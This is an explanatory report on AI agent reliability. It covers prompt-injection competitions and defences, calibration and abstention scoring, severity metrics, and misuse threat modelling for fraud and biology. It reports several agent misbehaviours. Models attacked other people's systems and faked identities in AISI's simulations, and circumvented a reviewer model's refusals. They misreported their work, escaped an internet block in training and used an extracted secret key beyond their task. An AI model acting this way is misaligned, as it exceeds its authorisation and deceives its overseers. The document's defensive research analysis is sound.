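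Users may not notice when an attack succeeds. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which an attack generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, an email assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. All the models were vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, so the participants were not running out of ideas.

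The participants could see the conversation their text would enter and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know as much, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, has since built benchmarks from attacks that participants found. In 2026, two developers reported the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds.

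| Model | Anthropic's report, July (1,130 attacks) | OpenAI's report, September (1,810 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

The columns are not comparable, as the two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. The sets of attacks differ, and OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested its own models without the extra safeguards. Within each column, the newest model does much better than its predecessor. OpenAI attributes Astra's gain to adversarial training on hostile text from an automated attacker. Both sets contain attacks that people had already found, so the results can't show how the models would fare against an attacker who studies the models themselves.

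Results also depend heavily on the kind of work. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Opus 5 did far better in Anthropic's July test of the same kind of work, where attacks succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios after 200 attempts at each.

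How often an attack succeeds also depends on its goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared fixed goals with goals close to what the user had asked for. On one of its benchmarks, no attack with a fixed goal succeeded against Claude Opus 5. When the goal was a wrong result close to the user's own task, 6.2% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 16.5% within three. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.1% of attacks with a fixed goal succeeded at the first attempt, compared with 14.4% of those with a goal close to the task, which rose to 32.0% within three attempts. A shop's agent that ignores irrelevant instructions may therefore still follow one to refund the wrong order.

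An attack that misses its goal can still make a model worse at its legitimate tasks. *INFUSE* (2026) judged 19.6% of attacks successful on average, but found that injected text cut GPT-4o-mini's success rate on its legitimate tasks from 77.5% to 62.6%. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the size of the drop may differ in current models.

### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Some defences are designed to limit the harm when hostile text fools the model. In Anthropic's products, probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Some products add a classifier as a second layer, which blocks dangerous actions before they take effect. Professional testers had ten attempts at each of 129 browser scenarios. Their attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 scenarios without these layers and in none with both.

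The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes this as a possible turning point, and notes that OpenAI said the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved. The result is impressive, but having no failures in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3% in similar ones. Anthropic also points out that one hostile text on a public page can reach every agent that reads it, so even a low failure rate could affect many people.

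OpenAI gives its agents a policy that tells them when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, the policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. These tests covered the agents' own mistakes as well as hostile settings, so they don't isolate the effect on prompt injection. The policy is also an instruction, so it works only when the model follows it.

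Pan and colleagues want the limits enforced outside the model. In their view, nothing an agent reads gives it permission to act, even if the agent has verified it. They recommend giving the agent only the permissions its task needs, and passing every action through an independent check that the agent can't switch off. For the refund agent, the payment service could send money only to the card used to pay for the order, so that no delivery note, however persuasive, could redirect a refund to a stranger.

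Information-flow control applies the same idea more generally. Software labels each piece of data by its origin, keeps the label attached as the agent works, and blocks any action that the rules don't allow for data of that origin. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed such a system, FIDES, to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically, by fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. If the rules and labels are right, the protection holds however the injected text is worded. This worst-case guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the truth of what it tells the customer.

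Such rules are hardest to write when users leave a lot to the agent. If a customer asks it to "sort out whatever the courier's note says", the note has to influence what the agent does. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user had specified the task fully and 66.7% when the user had left the choice of action open. A shop can reduce this risk by limiting its agent to a few well-defined actions, but the same limit would make a general-purpose assistant much less useful. Restricting which instructions the agent follows also doesn't protect it from false information. If the courier's note falsely reports a lost parcel, the agent may issue a refund for a parcel that arrived, even if it refunds the right customer on the right card.

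## Recognising likely failures and limiting their severity

The refund agent will get some cases wrong however well the shop tests and defends it. The harm from a mistake depends on how soon somebody notices it and whether the shop can undo it. Suppose the agent misreads a clause of the return policy. If it flags the case as uncertain and passes it to staff, they spend a few minutes sorting it out. If it instead pays an $80 refund that the customer isn't owed, without flagging it, and repeats the mistake 50 times a day for 30 days before anybody notices, the shop loses $120,000.

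Pan and colleagues cite a silent failure of this kind, a report by Deloitte Australia for the government that contained nonexistent references and an invented court quotation. The false references looked like the real ones, so a reader could find them only by checking. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. People notice a missing database sooner than a false reference, but they may not be able to recover the data.

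### Measuring stated confidence

Suppose the agent decides 100 return requests and states its confidence in each decision. It reports a confidence of 0.9 for 60 of them and gets 48 right. It reports 0.6 for the other 40 and gets 24 right. Its overall accuracy is 72%.

Calibration is agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. To measure it, a tester groups the answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

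calibration error = 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.06

All of the error comes from the confident group, where the agent was right 80% of the time instead of 90%. The result can also depend on how the decisions are grouped. If the agent had got 28 of the 40 less confident decisions right, it would still have been overconfident in the first group but underconfident in the second, with a calibration error of 0.10. A tester who put all 100 decisions in one group would have reported only 0.02, because the two errors partly cancel.

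Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The agent's 72 right and 28 wrong decisions make 2,016 pairs. The right decision has the higher confidence in 768 of them and the same confidence in 960, so

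AUROC = (768 + 960/2) ÷ 2,016 = 0.62

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Ties affect the score a lot when a model uses only a few confidence levels. Rabanser and colleagues describe their printed formula as equivalent to the standard measure, but it gives no credit for ties and would score this agent 0.38.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being right, the expected score is

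(*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This is smallest when *c* equals *q*, so a model does best by stating the true chance. The table compares the agent with two altered versions that make the same decisions.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6, as above | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.198 |
| 0.8 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.192 |
| 0.72 for every decision | 0 | 0.50 | 0.202 |

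The shop could produce the second version itself by reading every 0.9 as 0.8. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because relabelling the two confidence levels cannot identify which of the 60 confident decisions were wrong. The third version is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

Rabanser and colleagues define an agent's predictability score as 1 minus its Brier score, which makes it partly a measure of accuracy. An agent that always claims to be certain of success has a Brier score equal to its failure rate, so its predictability score rises whenever it makes fewer mistakes, even though its confidence carries no information.

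### Deciding when not to answer

A model abstains when it declines to answer or passes the case to someone else because it is unsure. If the refund agent decides only the cases where its confidence is 0.9, its accuracy rises from 72% to 80%, and its coverage (the share of cases it decides) falls to 60%. For every 100 cases, the shop avoids 16 wrong decisions, but staff have to handle 40 more cases, including 24 that the agent would have got right. Staff handle 2.5 extra cases for each mistake avoided, so abstention is worthwhile if a wrong decision costs the shop more than 2.5 times as much as a case handled by staff, assuming staff get those cases right.

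Most tests give a model no reason to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that right-or-wrong grading encourages models to state falsehoods confidently. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The refund agent would score 72 by deciding every case and only 48 by abstaining when unsure. Developers who train or select models by such scores will tend to get models that guess.

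Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, with the rule stated in the test's instructions. The test sets a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right then expects to earn

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering. This is positive when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *t*/(1 − *t*), which happens exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A model that knows its chances should therefore answer above the threshold and abstain below it. With *t* at 0.75, each error costs three points. The refund agent scores 72 − 3 × 28 = −12 if it decides everything, and 48 − 3 × 12 = 12 if it decides only the confident cases.

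The rule works only as well as the model's calibration. With *t* at 0.85, the agent would still decide its confident cases, because it estimates a 90% chance of being right. It is actually right 80% of the time, so it would lose 20 points where complete abstention would lose none. The tester also has to choose a *t* that suits the job. Someone brainstorming product names loses little from a bad suggestion, whereas a customer with a burning charger needs either a safe answer or a human. Long tasks are harder still, because the agent may need to stop after it has already changed something.

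### Whether current models know when to stop

Newer models in the Princeton agent study were better calibrated, but calibration and discrimination (how well confidence separates successes from failures) were both somewhat worse on the harder GAIA tasks, where abstaining would be most useful. The agents rated their confidence only after each task, so the results are more relevant to whether a person should check the work than to whether an agent would have stopped before doing damage.

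OpenAI tested something closer to abstention by giving models tasks that needed a web search when the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol also misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it hadn't made. These are large improvements from one model to the next, but the tasks were too unusual to show how often either model misleads people in ordinary use.

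It is also easier for an agent to admit that it lacks a tool than that it broke a rule. In AISI's study of cheating, models did not reliably report what they had done, even when the testers asked. A shop that relies on its agent to report failures will therefore miss some of the worst ones.

### Weighting failures by consequence

A test of severity counts the rules an agent breaks and gives more weight to those with worse consequences. For the airline agent in τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues checked whether it blocked unauthorised changes, charged and refunded the right amounts, verified customers' identities and resisted attempts to get round the policy. They combined frequency and severity in one score:

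safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

When the average severity of violations is 0.5, an agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks scores 0.95, and one that breaks a rule in 60% scores 0.70.

The score works well for comparing agents whose mistakes are common, but it can badly understate the harm from rare disasters. Suppose agent X makes a $10 mistake in 4% of conversations. Agent Y makes no small mistakes, but once in 100,000 conversations it wipes the order database, which costs $200,000. On the Princeton scale, where X's mistakes count 0.25 each and Y's count 1, X scores 0.99 and Y scores 0.99999. Yet X costs the shop an average of 40 cents per conversation, while Y costs two dollars. A test of 1,000 conversations would also have a 99% chance of missing Y's failure.

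Because of rare disasters like Y's, Rabanser and colleagues treat any deterioration in safety as a violation of a separate, hard constraint. OpenAI also reports severity levels separately. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. A monitoring model then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a wider plan against the user's wishes.

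Astra received 34 flags at level 3, compared with 73 for Sol, and neither received any at level 4. Astra also received flags at level 1 or 2 on more than 7,000 tasks (13.6%), so a single total across all levels would have consisted almost entirely of minor faults. In one of the level 3 cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack.

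Another language model simulated the tools in these tests. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it recognised the test, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

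### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

Because severe failures are rare in ordinary tasks, testers also build situations that make them more likely. AISI gave models difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Each challenge covered a limited set of systems, and AISI wanted to know whether a stuck model would attack other people's systems, in particular through a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other programs depend on. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so no real system was at risk. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

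According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Nobody had asked for these attacks. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

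Clearer instructions made the behaviour much rarer. In an earlier round of the same evaluation, reported in OpenAI's system card for Astra, it appeared in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they explicitly ruled out using it. The difference between 12% and the later 29.2% suggests that the exact rate depends heavily on the set-up. Even 0.4% is worrying for an action this serious, since a developer that ran 10,000 such tests would expect about 40 attacks.

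AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only because it had worked out that nobody would be hurt, the tests are much weaker evidence of how it would behave on the real internet. But a model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. According to OpenAI's system card, models from other companies did this with parts of a real environment in earlier security incidents, and then acted outside their limits.

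Earlier in the year, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with live internet access, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, and AISI identified this as a possible cause. That explanation fits the simulations, where explicit limits removed most of the attacks.

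The two models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own tests. In one, OpenAI set very hard hacking problems and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the service in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It says it did not train Astra on copies of the test, though Astra's training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. Astra may have learned to leave the test's own infrastructure alone without becoming as cautious about other people's software. Its result in OpenAI's test was a poor predictor of what it would do when AISI offered it a different way to cheat.

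### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes a company statement that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization, and how it communicates back to the user". Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and that the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name the evaluations.

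Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was nevertheless better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits. The refund agent has the same problem on a small scale. If the payment service rejects a refund, a lazy agent gives up and leaves the customer waiting, while an overpersistent one might issue store credit without permission. A test that counts only completed refunds would favour the overpersistent agent.

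OpenAI gave up a more capable model because of how it behaved when it failed, which is roughly what Rabanser and colleagues mean by a hard constraint. It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short, so OpenAI apparently accepted some remaining weakness there. Without the names and scores of the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 did badly on, outsiders can't tell how much the new model improved.

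### Permissions, confirmation steps and reversible actions

A deployer can limit the damage from a failure without predicting it. Pan and colleagues suggest giving an agent a standard operating procedure like one written for a junior employee. The procedure would specify the tools and targets the agent may use, what it must verify, when it must stop, and which actions need a person's approval. Permissions and independent checks outside the model would enforce it.

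In OpenAI's Codex coding tool, a second model reviews certain commands and can block them. In simulated office tasks where this reviewer had just refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs at the highest reasoning setting. It mostly retried similar commands, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra made no such attempts. When the obstacle was an ordinary warning, such as an access-denied message, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These cases were mostly low-stakes, but they show why a shop should not rely on a warning to stop a model.

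Confirmation steps make an agent ask before it acts. In simulated workplaces that OpenAI designed to invite mistakes, a confirmation policy reduced unauthorised transactions, but its effect on other faults was less consistent.

| Share of runs with the outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
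| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra, which was already more careful. It probably can't help when the agent doesn't realise that an action is risky, since the agent then has no reason to ask.

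Asking for permission also fails as a safeguard if the model treats any reply as approval. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. For the refund agent, the payment service could hold any large refund until a named member of staff releases it, so that the agent can't send the money by misreading a message.

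The shop can work out which refunds are worth checking. Suppose the agent pays 2% of refunds wrongly, a check costs $2 of staff time, and the person checking catches every mistake. Checking a refund of *L* dollars then saves an average of 0.02 × *L* dollars, so it pays for itself above $100. If the shop holds each payment for a day and can recover 80% of the mistaken ones, the expected loss from an unchecked refund falls to 0.004 × *L* dollars, and a check pays for itself only above $500. When actions can be reversed, staff therefore have to approve fewer of them. That matters for safety as well as cost, because people who see hundreds of routine requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

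Containing a failure and reversing its effects both depend on acting quickly. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. An agent can do a lot in that time, so a deployer may want the alarm to suspend the agent's access automatically, even though false alarms would sometimes interrupt its work.

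Some actions can't be reversed. The shop can reclaim a refund or restore a database from a backup, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. In OpenAI's workplace tests, misdirected data was also the most common remaining fault in both models under the confirmation policy. The safest measure against such disclosures is to restrict what the agent can read, for example by having the order system show it only the orders of the customer it is talking to.

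## Working out how a model will be misused

Nobody can list every misuse of a general-purpose model in advance, so developers use threat modelling to find the ones that matter most. They describe who might misuse a model, why, and by which steps, then estimate how much the model would help and how much harm would follow. The same questions work for careless users, although in security a "threat" usually means a hostile person.

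### Two threat models

The table applies these questions to a person who relies on a general chatbot for a medical decision, and to criminals who commit fraud on a large scale. The steps for fraud are the six stages in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), which are based on British fraud law and past incidents.

| Question | Medical decisions | Fraud at scale |
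|---|---|---|
| Who? | Someone with a new symptom and no medical training | A criminal, alone or in a group |
| What is the aim? | To decide whether to see a doctor | To get money or personal data from many victims |
| With what resources? | A phone, and whatever the person notices and thinks to mention | Time, some technical skill, bank accounts to receive the money |
| By which steps? | Describe the symptom, read the answer, stay at home | Plan, research victims, fake an identity, deceive victims, avoid detection, expand |
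| Where does the model contribute? | It supplies the reassurance | Mainly in research and writing |
| How bad is the result? | Usually harmless, occasionally fatal | From a small loss to someone's life savings |

Numbers can then be attached to the steps. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million health questions a day and 1% of them describe an emergency. The model wrongly reassures 2% of the people in those emergencies, and a quarter of the people it reassures stay at home as a result. The number who miss urgent care each day is

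1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 50

These figures are invented, but a developer could estimate the first three from logs and tests. The last is harder to estimate because the conversation usually ends before the person decides what to do. Tests can also underestimate the 2% figure if they use complete descriptions of symptoms, since a worried person may leave out the symptom that matters.

How much a model adds to fraud depends on which step limits the criminals. Suppose a gang can keep up 100 conversations a month with potential victims, 5% of whom agree to pay, and its bank accounts can receive ten payments before the banks close them. The gang collects five payments. If a model writes the messages and the gang can manage 1,000 conversations, 50 people agree to pay, but the gang can still collect only ten payments. The model has increased conversations tenfold but only doubled the fraud,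 which can't grow further unless the accounts can receive more payments before the banks close them.

### Choosing remedies in order

The product-safety order of design first, then guards, then information applies to both threat models. A developer can't remove medicine from a general chatbot without losing a great many useful answers, but it can design out part of the hazard by training the model to ask about danger signs before reassuring anyone. A guard could be a separate program that looks for descriptions of emergencies and displays the emergency number, whatever the model has written. A notice that the chatbot is not a doctor is only information, and it works only if someone who has just read a reassuring answer reconsiders because of it.

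Informing the user is even weaker against fraud, because the user is the criminal. A developer might remove a hazard by leaving out a feature, such as one that copies a stranger's voice from a short recording. Guards include filters on the model and a bank's delay on first payments to a new recipient. Informing potential victims can still help.

Princeton CITP (2024), from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that many of the most effective defences belong where attacks arrive, which for disinformation is usually a social media platform. It recommends that developers give the people who run these platforms early access to models and to tools for detecting misuse. Defending where the attack arrives also makes sense in the fraud example, because the bank can stop a payment whichever model wrote the message.

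### What the NIST draft recommends

NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on deliberate misuse, recommends that developers start this work before training a model. They would first look at "proxy models", existing models with similar capabilities, and collect evidence of how often people have misused them, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards have worked.

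The developer then writes a threat profile for each misuse, covering the actor, the chain of tasks, the model's relevance to each task and the resulting harm. One capability may need several profiles, because a criminal group and a state might use it differently. For each profile, the developer estimates the likelihood and the impact, taking into account how many such actors there are, what tools they already have and what physical obstacles they face. Later it compares its predictions with what happened.

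The developer also decides in advance which safeguards each expected capability would require and what it will do if those safeguards are inadequate. If safety depends on keeping the model's parameters secret, the institute advises against developing the model until the developer can protect it from theft.

Testers can begin with cheap tests. If a model fails at tasks related to the harm, it probably lacks the capability, provided the testers have tried to improve its performance with better prompts, tools and further training. A high score is a reason to run more expensive tests, but it is less conclusive because a model may do well on a benchmark and still be of little use in realistic conditions.

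Red teams then try to defeat the safeguards. They can't build a real weapon as a test, so they work on a substitute task, which should be at least as easy as the real one. If it were harder, a red team's failure would give false reassurance. The institute also recommends giving the team at least as much information as an attacker would have, and making the task easier if the team has less time or expertise than an attacker would.

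NIST revised the first draft after comments from more than 70 experts. In one comment, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) objected to basing a release decision on estimated risk, because the estimates are still unreliable. In the medical example, if each of the three percentages could be wrong by a factor of two, the number of people who miss urgent care could be anywhere from 6 to 400 a day.

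Capability thresholds are levels of ability that a model may reach only if the developer has suitable safeguards in place. One reason to prefer them to risk thresholds is that developers can measure abilities more reliably than risks, though somebody still has to decide which abilities matter. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, every current threshold for biological weapons refers to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and developers must judge for themselves what that means.

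In its comments on the second draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) asked for independent experts, including social scientists, to help write the threat profiles, because even technical staff who know a developer's model well may know little about how criminals behave. CDT also pointed out that many of the draft's steps would help with accidental harms, which the draft excludes.

### Capability tests, uplift trials and observed abuse

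A capability test measures what a model can do. An uplift trial measures how much better people do with the model than without it, ideally by randomly assigning who gets to use it. Observed abuse shows what people have done, but only after release and only when somebody detects it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* says that criminals already use AI in impersonation scams and cybercrime. Mai and colleagues, also at the institute, point out that incident reports rarely specify the model or how well its defences worked.

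Capability tests in biology look alarming. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about failed laboratory experiments. It also found that non-experts using models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a hazardous procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% in the group with models.

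A novice with a plan written by a model still has to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this step in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. The models ran without their safety classifiers. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

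Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against the very large effect they had planned for, but weak evidence that models make no difference.

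Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with models did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than one specified in advance.

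The trial and the written plans don't contradict each other. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and text is a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and people with a model requested the right materials no more often than people without one.

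The UK AI Security Institute also reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but it gives no figures. The link may arise because motivated people both use the model more and succeed more often. Hong and colleagues found no such link on the cell-growing task. They warn against treating their result as a worst case, because they tested older models and people with little practice using them. Their study also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real process harder.

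Mai and colleagues tested how capable 14 models were of helping with fraud. They wrote scenarios for romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, and varied the criminal from a lone amateur to an organised group. Each model received a fixed series of 12 requests per scenario, two for each stage of the fraud. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 6 on how ready they were to use and, separately, on how much they added to a basic web search.

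Across 20,088 tests, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2 for readiness, meaning the model refused or gave generic information. On the information scale, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Only 5.6% of answers were ready to use or better. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave limited help, but a low average is less reassuring when a criminal can discard bad answers and ask again. The tests also covered only text, although much reported AI fraud uses fake images and video.

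Two of the 14 were "uncensored" models, meaning that somebody had removed their safety training. They gave ready-to-use answers 22.5% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the research, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, attributes almost all the most helpful answers to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which the two uncensored models account for only about a fifteenth of the tests. At 22.5%, they would have produced roughly a quarter of the ready-to-use answers. Most of the others must have come from models with their ordinary safety training, which gave such answers less often but made up far more of the tests.

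The study also has no measured comparison with a search engine. Instead, police and policy experts helped judge what a basic search would find. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that a measured comparison would have been stronger.

### What to compare a model with

Princeton CITP argued in its comment on the first NIST draft that developers should judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing tools. Refusing to write a fraudster's script prevents little harm if a search engine would supply the same one, and the refusal may also turn away honest people. CITP wanted developers to compare each model with search engines, Wikipedia and models already on the market, and to concentrate on misuses where the added risk is demonstrably high. Where the added risk is low, it suggested considering alternatives to delaying a release, such as helping likely targets defend themselves.

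Schuett and colleagues were more cautious about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. A developer can't recall such a model or stop people from removing its safeguards. They therefore advised developers not to release the parameters of a model more capable than all existing ones.

Both comments compare a new model with what already exists, so they disagree mainly about what to do when nobody knows how much risk the model adds. The laboratory trial, for example, did not show that models help novices, which would weaken the case for restrictions under CITP's approach. But it also could not rule out that models help them a lot, and a developer that published a model's parameters because of this result could not reverse the decision if a later trial found that they do.

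Competitors' models don't provide the fairly stable reference point that search engines do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies explicitly or implicitly used rivals' models for comparison. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to do so only if the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, to announce the change, and to remain more protective than the rival.

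The argument for such a clause is that one company's caution achieves little if a criminal can switch to another company's model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) adds that fixed historical standards are clear and consistent but could hinder development, depending on what other companies do.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could apply the clause correctly, because it would have to know a rival's capabilities and safeguards even though developers struggle to assess their own. They also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

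The argument also fails for careless misuse, because the harm from bad health advice grows with the number of people who receive it. Suppose two chatbots each answer half of the million daily health questions. One wrongly reassures 2% of people in an emergency and the other 4%, so by the earlier calculation 75 people a day miss urgent care. If the developer of the better chatbot relaxes its safeguards to match the other's, the number rises to 100. Few patients would choose a chatbot for its weaker safeguards, as a fraudster might.

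Even for deliberate misuse, small increases add up. Suppose 5% of novices can complete some harmful task with a search engine, and each new model raises the success rate by a tenth of its previous value. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after eight releases the rate is 10.7%. Similarly, *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if ten competing companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10%.

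*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently specify whether they compare a model with the technology available before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. The choice of baseline also affects what a trial can detect. A trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the first step in the example, from 5% to 5.5%, but fewer than 400 to detect the accumulated rise from 5% to 10.7%. A developer that always includes a group with only a search engine can therefore find an increase that comparisons between successive models would almost certainly miss.

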